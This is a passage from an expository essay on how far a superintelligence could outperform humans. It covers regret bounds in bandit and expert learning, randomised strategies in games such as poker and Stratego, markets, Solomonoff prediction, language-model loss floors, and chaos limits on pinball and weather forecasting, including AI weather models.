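If one machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%, then $\Delta = 0.1$ and $D \approx 0.0204$. The player must try the worse machine about $49 \ln T$ times, or roughly 450 times in 10,000 rounds and 680 in a million. Each try loses a tenth of a payout on average, so the unavoidable loss is about 45 payouts in 10,000 rounds and 68 in a million.

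The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on a good machine too soon. Suppose a machine has paid out half the time in its first $k$ plays. Its true payout rate might be slightly above 60%, and the probability of that much bad luck is roughly $e^{-kD}$. A player who wrongly abandons the best machine loses a little in every remaining round, so the total loss is proportional to $T$. To keep the expected loss small, the player must keep testing until the probability of this mistake is about $1/T$, which takes $k = \ln T / D$ plays.

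A superintelligence would have to make these tests too, because the only way to learn how often a machine pays is to play it. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that reach their bound in the long run, so a superintelligence could eventually do almost no better than a person who uses one. A person who divides the plays equally between the machines loses about 500 payouts in 10,000 rounds instead of 45.

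Extra knowledge loosens the limit. Suppose an agent knows that one machine pays out on 60% of plays and the other on 50%, but not which is which. Every play of either machine is evidence about both, so the agent can settle on the better one without repeatedly checking the other. Its total expected loss stays below a fixed amount, however long it plays.

### What a weaker player can secure

In some games, there is a limit to how much a player can win by being cleverer than the opponent. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many strategies has a *value*, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee against any opponent and that the second player can stop the first from exceeding. To guarantee the value, a player often has to choose at random, and it takes skill to choose with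 the right probabilities.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who rolls a die to pick each move with probability one third wins, draws and loses equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, both players' average score is therefore zero. A superintelligence that could not predict the die would have no advantage over a person who used one.

A predictable player does worse. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Any opponent who notices, superintelligent or not, can play paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. Against someone whose every move is foreseeable, the gain is a full point per round. Steinhardt points out that anyone losing to a better player can stop the losses by randomising.

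The random numbers must also be secret. A commenter on *Can noise have power?* recalls that in the first rock-paper-scissors contest for computer programs, one entry worked out the state of the random-number generator and played the move that would beat the next move it generated.

The safe probabilities depend on the payoffs and are not always equal. If a win with rock transfers two points from the loser to the winner instead of one, the game's value is still zero, but the safe mixture becomes half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this mixture breaks even on average because it gains one point half the time and loses two points a quarter of the time. Playing each move a third of the time would lose an average of a third of a point per round against that opponent. In a larger game, finding the right mixture can take an enormous amount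 of computation, and a superintelligence could have a large advantage there.

Bluffing in poker shows how the right mixture works when information is hidden. In a simple version, the pot is 1 and a player privately draws either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal probability. The player may bet another 1, and the opponent must then match the bet or give up the pot. If the player doesn't bet, the better hand wins the pot.

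A player who never bluffs wins only half a pot per hand on average, because the opponent gives up whenever the player bets. Always bluffing also averages half a pot, because the opponent matches every bet. Bluffing with half of the losing cards guarantees an average of three quarters of a pot, because the opponent then does equally well by matching or giving up.

Playing safely means winning less against weak opponents. The person with the die averages zero even against someone who plays rock every time, while a superintelligence that noticed the habit would win every round. In a tournament of predictable players, the superintelligence would finish far ahead of the person with the die, even though it would have no advantage against that person. The guarantee also requires exactly two players with opposed interests, because with three players, two can work together against the third. Brown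 and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, mention this as a reason to test poker programs in two-player games.

### Poker, Stratego and Generals.io

Poker was the first hidden-information game played in serious human competition for which researchers nearly computed the perfect mixture. The program Cepheus, announced in 2015, plays limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how two copies of a learning algorithm played each other and adjusted their choices to reduce regret. If both players' regret per hand shrinks towards zero, neither can gain much by switching to another fixed strategy, so their average strategies approach the safe mixture.

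The remaining error of such a strategy is its *exploitability*, the amount by which a perfect opponent could push its average result below the value of the game. Bowling and colleagues set a limit of a thousandth of a big blind (the standard unit of stakes) per hand, and Cepheus met it. They chose the limit by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a perfect opponent would still have a one-in-20 chance of not being ahead after that many hands.

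A superintelligence could therefore gain almost nothing through better play against a person who followed Cepheus's strategy exactly. It could still gain from being the dealer. TechGraphs' *Researchers Create Computer Program You'll Never Beat At Poker* reports that the dealer has an edge of 0.088 big blinds per hand, 88 times the limit on Cepheus's error. Players cancel out this edge by taking turns as dealer.

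No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes, has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to solve in the same way. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals at the two-player version over 120,000 hands in 20 days. Brown and Sandholm built it to compute a rough plan for the whole game in advance and work out finer plans during play. It also used the professionals' moves to find where its plan needed improvement.

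Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, between three and four times the standard error, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because the compulsory bet alternates between one big blind and half of one. The professionals lost about a fifth as much. Perfect play would have let them at least break even on average, so they could have improved by at least 0.147 big blinds per hand.

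Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible configurations, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when that piece fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learned by playing itself, and during a match it estimates what the hidden pieces are and tests possible moves against those estimates.

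Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over 20 games, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks and paid Niemeijer extra for each win or draw. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

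These margins are surprising in a game with so much chance. Strong Stratego players have to randomise and take risks, so good players beat top players more often than in chess, and a former championship runner-up calls the usual margins between top players razor thin. Ataraxos's result shows that the best humans were still far from perfect play, even though they were close to one another.

If players take turns moving first, perfect play in Stratego scores at least 50% on average against anyone, counting a draw as half a win. Niemeijer scored 15% against Ataraxos over 20 games, so a rough estimate of his room for improvement is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points. The true figure could be larger, because nobody knows how far Ataraxos is from perfect play. Sokota and colleagues also won all four 50-game series against top players of Barrage Stratego, a faster variant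 in which luck matters more.

The same pattern appears in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players act in real time and see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. The two humans won 26% and 36% of their games against it, while a perfect player would have won at least half on average.

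All these programs could practise in an exact simulation with fixed rules and a clear winner, an advantage few people have in business, war or politics. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for decisions that a fast and accurate simulator can reproduce. Where nobody can write down the rules or the payoffs, a weaker party can't compute a safe mixture of moves, and a stronger one can't practise against itself millions of times.

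### Patterns that disappear when traders use them

Financial markets fit neither of Wiener's devils, because finding a pattern in prices can make it disappear even though the market as a whole does not plan to deceive anyone. Suppose a share reliably rises from 100 to 101 every Monday. Traders who notice will buy on Friday, which pushes up Friday's price. They keep buying until the remaining rise no longer covers their costs and risk, and the Monday pattern disappears.

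The more traders know about the pattern, the less of it survives. Suppose every thousand shares bought on Friday raise the price by 0.10 for all buyers, and ignore trading costs. If only one trader knows about the Monday rise, that trader earns the most by buying 5,000 shares. This raises the price to 100.50 and leaves a gain of 0.50 per share, for a profit of 2,500. If nine traders know and each buys the most profitable amount given what the others buy, they buy 9,000 shares in total. The remaining gain is 0.10 per share, and each trader earns 100.

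Published research seems to have this effect on real prices. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), followed 97 patterns that academics had reported in American share returns. Profits from trading on these patterns were 26% lower in the years after the original studies' data ended, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop may mean that some patterns were partly luck. The further drop suggests that traders read the papers and acted on them.

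Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that market prices can't reflect all available information if the information is costly, because if they did, nobody would have a reason to pay for it. Some profit has to remain for those who do the research, and an agent that could do the research more cheaply could keep more of that profit.

Investors who cannot match a superintelligence can protect themselves by holding every share in proportion to its market value, much as a rock-paper-scissors player can by choosing moves with a die. They then earn the market's average return before costs, however clever the other traders are. A trader who beats that average does so at the expense of others who fall below it. So a superintelligence could earn far more than these investors, but it could not easily push them below the average by picking shares better.

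Traders can remove only the patterns they have found, so prices that look random to every current trader may still contain a pattern they have not detected. A superintelligence that found it first could profit, but its profits would shrink as its own trades and those of imitators gradually removed the pattern.

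## Finding structure in what looks like noise

An agent can benefit from an undiscovered pattern only if it considers that pattern as a hypothesis. Considering more hypotheses makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also more likely that a wrong one will look good by chance. For learners who follow experts, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much that risk reduces performance.

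### The price of a larger comparison set

Seldin's guarantee for Hedge, $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$, is twice as large as it needs to be. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi gave a tighter one in 2006, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. Whatever the losses, Hedge's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8},$$

where $\eta$ sets how sharply Hedge cuts an expert's weight after a mistake. If $\eta$ is small, the learner is slow to abandon poor experts and the first term is large. If $\eta$ is large, the learner chases lucky streaks and the second term is large. The best choice makes the two terms equal, and they then add up to $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. That is also the formula for the lead of the luckiest coin-tossing expert, so when $N$ and $T$ are large no method can guarantee less.

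Suppose a forecaster answers yes or no in 10,000 rounds. With ten experts to follow, the bound is 107 extra errors. Now suppose the rounds consist of 1,000 recognisable situations that each come up ten times. A rulebook assigns a yes or no to each situation, so there are $2^{1000}$ possible rulebooks, a number with 302 digits. If the comparison set contains all of them, the bound rises only to 1,862 extra errors, because it depends on the logarithm of the set's size.

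If the best of the ten experts makes 4,000 errors and the best rulebook makes 1,000, the forecaster can guarantee an expected total of at most 4,107 errors using the experts and 2,862 using the rulebooks. The rulebooks give the better guarantee as long as the best one makes fewer than 2,245 errors.

A good record in hindsight proves little in a set this large. If every answer depended on a fair coin, the best rulebook would still make only about 3,770 errors, because it would match the majority of the ten tosses in each situation. The forecaster would expect 5,000 errors with either set. A larger comparison set helps a superintelligence only where the extra hypotheses capture real structure.

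Computation can be a bigger obstacle than regret. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes Hedge, which updates one weight per expert after every round. Nobody could store $2^{1000}$ weights, since the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. For the rulebooks, the forecaster can instead keep one weight for "yes" and one for "no" in each situation, 2,000 numbers in all, and choose answers with exactly the same probabilities as the full method.

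Other large sets can also be handled without checking every member. A forecaster who may switch among ten experts three times in 10,000 rounds has about $10^{15}$ possible sequences to choose from. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes a method for competing with the best of them. Its computing time can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, and its regret stays within a constant factor of the best achievable.

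### A sequence that is noise only to some observers

An equally large set of experts may have no usable shortcut. For example, each expert could predict the output of a strong pseudorandom generator for a different 1,000-bit seed. There are again $2^{1000}$ experts, and one of them never errs.

An observer with unlimited computing power can find that expert quickly by predicting each digit with a majority vote of the seeds that fit the digits so far. Every mistake rules out at least half of those seeds, so the observer makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. An observer limited to a feasible amount of computation makes about 500,000 mistakes in the first million digits.

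Finzi and colleagues prove a corresponding result about entropy. The output's true entropy can't exceed the length of the seed, which is 1,000 bits here. But for any observer with feasible computing time, a million digits have nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure to learn.

A superintelligence bound by physics could not try every seed, so it would predict the output no better than humans unless it found a flaw in the generator. But cryptographers keep only generators that have survived years of attack. Nobody selects natural processes for being hard to predict, so patterns in apparent natural noise may be easier to find, though some of that noise may have no pattern.

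### Learning costs are finite

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that takes a weighted average of the forecasts from every probability distribution a computer program can calculate. Each distribution starts with a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The predictor then shifts weight towards the distributions that forecast well.

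Suppose the true distribution has complexity $K$. The predictor then gives any sequence of events at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that the true distribution does. So its expected log loss, added up over the whole future, exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities by at most about $K$ bits. Solomonoff's own result, which *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* takes as its starting point, limits the squared error. If $p_t$ is the true probability of a one at step $t$ of a binary sequence and $m_t$ the predictor's,

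$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(m_t - p_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K \;\approx\; 0.35\,K.$$

If $K$ is 1,000, the sum never exceeds 347. On average, the predictor's probabilities can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times, even over an endless sequence. If the sequence is fully determined, the number of wrong predictions is also of the order of $K$, according to *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

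Learning doesn't remove true randomness. On a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, Solomonoff's predictor eventually assigns heads a probability of 0.7. Its average Brier score is then 0.21, the same as that of anyone who knows the coin's bias.

The theorem also shows when a lead keeps growing. Suppose the dealer who had a 90% coin and a 50% coin picked between them by a fixed hidden rule instead of at random. The total gap between two forecasters who both eventually learned the rule would be finite, even if one learned it much faster. A forecaster who never considered such a rule would keep forecasting 0.7 and lose 0.04 points per toss indefinitely, or 400 points in every 10,000 tosses.

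*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, as is any other predictor with the same guarantee, so no machine can run it. A superintelligence could only approximate it, using programs short enough to find and fast enough to run. The avoidable loss, though finite, can also be enormous. If the simplest adequate description of an economy took a trillion bits, the theorem would allow a trillion bits of avoidable loss, and the predictor might keep incurring it for as long as the economy existed.

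### How predictable is text?

Written language is one of the few complicated things for which researchers have tried to measure the unavoidable loss. A language model gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, and developers score these probabilities by log loss. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

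$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

to their losses. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it learned from. The last two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, so $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". They put it at 1.69 nats per token, a nat being about 1.44 bits.

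This floor is an extrapolation, because no model has reached it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fit was off because the fitting program stopped too early.

The correction raises the floor by only 7%, but it shrinks the estimated room for improvement by a larger proportion. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the avoidable loss is about 0.23 nats under the original formula and about 0.16 under the corrected one. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counts the models' parameters in three different ways and gets nearly the same floor each time.

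The shape of the assumed curve matters far more. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same results. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used gave a floor of 0.219, while a more flexible one gave a floor of zero. The flexible formula also fitted the data better and more accurately predicted the losses of three larger training runs. The data probably do little to establish where the curve ends, since a floor of zero, taken literally, means that a big enough model could predict every line a programmer will write, which is hard to believe.

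Even when the formula is fixed, different curves can fit the same data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

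*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated the floor again using web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Its best fit is 0.317 nats per byte (a byte is roughly one English character), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The fit alone would have allowed floors up to 0.352, but the range stops at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. Anywhere from 0 to 22% of that model's loss on this text may therefore be avoidable.

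Even a perfect fit would not isolate the entropy of text. The floor would include the loss from any weakness that all the models share and that more size and data don't fix. It would also include the loss on any pseudorandom strings on web pages, such as passwords and keys. The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text a model can use.

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of a passage. He concluded that seeing more than about 100 characters of earlier text would hardly help. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated his game with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). On ordinary web text, the models' predictions kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters.

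Scheibner and colleagues also checked for long-range structure without a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occurred at a given distance in a large body of text. They found weak correlations at distances of thousands of characters. Shannon's bounds for 100 characters have held up, and at least one later researcher suspected from Shannon's data that predictions would keep improving with longer context. But people could not play Shannon's guessing game well enough at such lengths to test this. AI models found usable structure there that Shannon's human guessers had not revealed, though each addition to the context helps only a little. With poems, however, predictions seemed to stop improving beyond some length.

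People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses on passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, also beat every one of them.

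Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, because it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. Few people have reason to train for years at guessing tokens, so the result may not carry over to skills they do practise. But it shows that humans can fall far below the best achievable performance even when a task is partly random.

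### Has humanity used up the regularity?

The claim that superintelligence could hardly outperform humans assumes that humans have already found nearly all the structure that any agent could use. Some people who expect superintelligence to be powerful argue that nobody has shown this, and that the usual argument for such a limit would also support false conclusions.

According to that argument, plans require prediction, and chaotic systems are common and become unpredictable after a while, so no agent can plan very far. If this meant that a superintelligence could achieve little, the same would be true of humans, yet humans have built power grids and eradicated smallpox by finding the predictable parts of the world and working with those. Anyone arguing for a ceiling at today's human level must explain why this process should stop now, when most people expect science to continue for a long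 time. They must also rule out every way of avoiding unpredictable systems or making them more stable.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who infers a low ceiling from chaos alone. It is weaker against the claim that people are near the limit at particular tasks, such as geopolitical forecasting. Humans can make progress in general and still have nothing left to learn about tic-tac-toe. Much scientific progress has also come from new instruments and data, so it doesn't show that a smarter agent could have made the same discoveries from the old data.

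Anyone who claims that apparent noise has hidden structure also needs evidence, because structure that nobody has found is only a presumption. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that explains why those who believe there is no structure can't simply prove it. Every formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and the system can't prove, for any particular record, that its shortest description is longer than that limit. So nobody can prove that a long record of share prices is patternless. Yet almost all possible records are patternless. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

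The same few physical laws underlie all of the world's records, so those records are not a random sample of all possible strings. That is a reason to expect some undiscovered structure, but it doesn't let us estimate how much there is, or whether anyone could find it with a feasible amount of computation. Estimates have to come from individual fields. In text and Stratego, machine results have shown that people were far from the limit.

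Agreement among experts is poor evidence that they have reached the limit of what can be predicted. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Combining the models' forecasts cancels the errors on which they disagree. Those errors made up only 5% to 15% of the avoidable loss, assuming the highest plausible value for the unavoidable loss, and a lower value would make the share smaller. The models shared the rest of their avoidable errors, so comparing the models with one another would not have revealed these errors. Human experts who have read the same books and learned the same methods may also share errors.

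## Chaos and the horizon of physical prediction

In some parts of physics, people know the rules exactly but still can't predict very far ahead, because they can't measure the starting state precisely enough. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Edward Lorenz, in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963), found this behaviour in a simple set of equations for rising and sinking fluid. The equations contain no randomness, yet slightly different starting states can lead to very different later ones.

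Suppose a forecast starts with an error $\delta_0$, and the error grows at a rate $\lambda$. After a time $t$ it has reached $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. If the forecast is useless once the error exceeds some tolerable size $\Delta$, it lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

When $\Delta$ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, $T$ is the *prediction horizon*, after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. Better measurement reduces $\delta_0$, but this lengthens $T$ only logarithmically. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the horizon by one day, and extending it by ten days requires measurements 1,024 times as accurate.

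### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The 12-bounce limit on pinball comes from this formula. Heninger simplifies the game to three round disks of radius $R = 2$ cm with gaps of $L = 5$ cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed.

Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $db$ apart. A ball whose path would miss the disk's centre by $b$ hits the surface at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by $2\,d\theta$. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

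$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db.$$

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ m, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it.

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely adds only 4.3 more, because $5^{4.3}$ is about 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement reaches the size of an atom and adds another 4.3. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence might predict better than people after about eight bounces, if it could design sharper cameras or more exact parts. Extra thinking would not help, since anyone can work out the path with a straightedge and compass.

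Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out anything finer than atomic precision. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain, and the velocity error then grows in the same way. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the quantum limit comes later than Heninger claims. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation that balances the two errors gives a combined error of about $10^{-17}$ m, which allows about 22 bounces. The jiggling atoms on the surfaces of the ball and disks would disrupt the prediction long before that. Even at the quantum limit, a ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only ten bounces.

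A quantum description of the ball would not remove the limit, because it replaces the ball's position with a wave that spreads at the same rate as the classical error. Once the wave covers the board, the theory gives only probabilities for where the ball will turn up, and the outcome is as random as the timing of radioactive decay.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

Apart from quantum effects, the formula sets no maximum horizon, because a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids do have a maximum horizon. In these fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the error cannot lengthen that time indefinitely. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect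 and maggoty apples* explains that this work was the basis for Lorenz's 1972 talk on the butterfly effect. His 1963 equations could not have supported the talk, because they don't describe how motions of different sizes affect one another.

Air moves in eddies of many sizes, from small gusts to storms thousands of kilometres wide. Errors double faster in small eddies than in large ones, and they spread from the small to the large. Suppose an error in eddies of one size takes a certain time to spoil the motion of eddies twice as wide. In a common kind of turbulence, whose energy falls with wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves per unit of distance) as $k^{-5/3}$, halving the size of the eddies multiplies this time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. If the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days, an error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies reaches them within

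$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

Instruments that could measure eddies half as wide would add one more term to the sum, but the terms shrink so quickly that the total never passes 13.5 days. The five days for the last step are only an illustration, and the sum has a finite limit however long that step is.

The argument depends on how energy is spread across the sizes. If energy falls as $k^{-3}$, each step takes about the same time, the sum has no limit, and better instruments can always extend the forecast. The real atmosphere has a slope near $-3$ for large weather systems and near $-5/3$ below about 400 km. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow, while its best-known results assume the $-5/3$ slope even for large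 weather systems.

The familiar two-week figure is older than Lorenz's paper. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, which they judged enough to ruin a forecast. Later researchers have tested the figure with far more detailed models.

### How close forecasters are

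Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), ran the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from six starting dates, ten times per date with errors typical of current measurements and ten times with errors a tenth as large. The ordinary 15-day forecast missed a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. A second run, started with only the reduced error, predicted slightly mild weather in Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were near normal. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the first differed from the real weather.

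Zhang and colleagues concluded that forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. A forecast counts as useful if the departures from normal pressure patterns that it predicts have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. Measuring the starting state of the atmosphere ten times as accurately would extend the useful range by up to five days, but by much less for thunderstorms. The three days already gained are valuable. Five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane positions had smaller errors in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

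In slides for a workshop at ECMWF, the meteorologist George Craig estimates how much forecasts could still improve. By a measure based on how far the winds in nearly identical runs drift apart, ECMWF's forecasts last 7 days. A perfect model with today's starting errors would reach 8.5 days, and the limit is 13 days. A superintelligence could therefore extend these forecasts by at most six days, nearly doubling their length. A better model of the atmosphere would add only a day and a half, and the other four and a half days would require more accurate knowledge of the starting weather. Some of that knowledge might come from cleverer use of existing observations, but new instruments would help human forecasters too.

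### AI weather models

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on many measures for forecasts of up to ten days. Developers train them on about 40 years of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. A typical network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) puts the networks' speed at 10,000 to 100,000 times that of conventional models.

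Few experts had expected this to work. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past records alone, and one estimate put the data required at $10^{30}$ years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how weather changes, and they can apply what they learned in one region to similar events in another. People had mistaken a limit on searching for close matches for a limit on all forecasting from past records.

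The two-week limit might be a mistake of the same kind. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested whether any starting state would make GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, follow the real weather for longer. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 starting state, compared it with what happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, first matching two days of weather and then extending the period by three days at a time.

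They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The tuned starts reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used higher numerical precision and tuned the starts to match 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful, by the same 0.6 threshold, for 27.5 days, and remained detectably better than the untuned ones for 33 days. The changes to the starting states were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so each tuned start was a plausible guess at the true weather that day.

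But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the tuning used the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict. Similarly, a pinball player who had watched a ball's whole path could use a simulator to work out which launch would have produced it. This would show that a suitable launch exists, but it wouldn't help the player choose one before the next game. Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof and say they have no way to find such starting states in real time.

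Two of their results suggest that would be hard. The tuning made some similar corrections on most days, but adding the average correction to the ordinary starting states reduced the error by only 1% to 2% over 30 days. Most of the benefit came from changes specific to each day. For temperature and wind, even the corrections from a day or two earlier were a poor guide to the ones needed on a given day.

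### Does GraphCast show how predictable the atmosphere is?

Vonich and Hakim's result extends the limit for the real atmosphere only if the tuning made the starting states more accurate. The tuning might instead have added errors that cancel GraphCast's own. To check, they gave the tuned states to another network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21% at four days, where the improvement peaked, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the correction was therefore real, or at least common to both networks, but much of it helped only GraphCast.

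There was already reason to doubt how much we can learn about the limit from such networks. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather starting states with tiny differences. In physics-based models such differences grow very fast at first, which is why the limit is fixed. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts forever. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather even shrinks random disturbances at first, and that they take about four days to return to their original size.

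In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test with six networks, including GraphCast, using starting differences a thousandth the size of today's errors. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. No network reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no early burst of growth. In others, the burst came from rounding errors in graphics processors and was unrelated to rain. It disappeared in two networks when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors. In coarser versions of the physics-based model, the limit was 12 to 13 days. Chen and colleagues tested four networks that produce a range of possible forecasts, and these also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

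Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the problem to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, the growth of tiny errors looked more like it does in physics-based models, but the forecasts got worse. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version's for only 2. The 1-hour version also runs 24 times as often, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. But a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones showed a similar pattern. A network trained only on coarse records of the slow variables predicted them about seven times as accurately as one trained on everything in full detail.

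The extra detail wouldn't hurt an ideal forecaster, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The networks may forecast well partly because they have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. In another test, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict earlier weather from later weather, and it stayed accurate up to 6.5 days back. Physical equations can't do this, because friction and mixing erase information and errors grow rapidly when the equations run in reverse.

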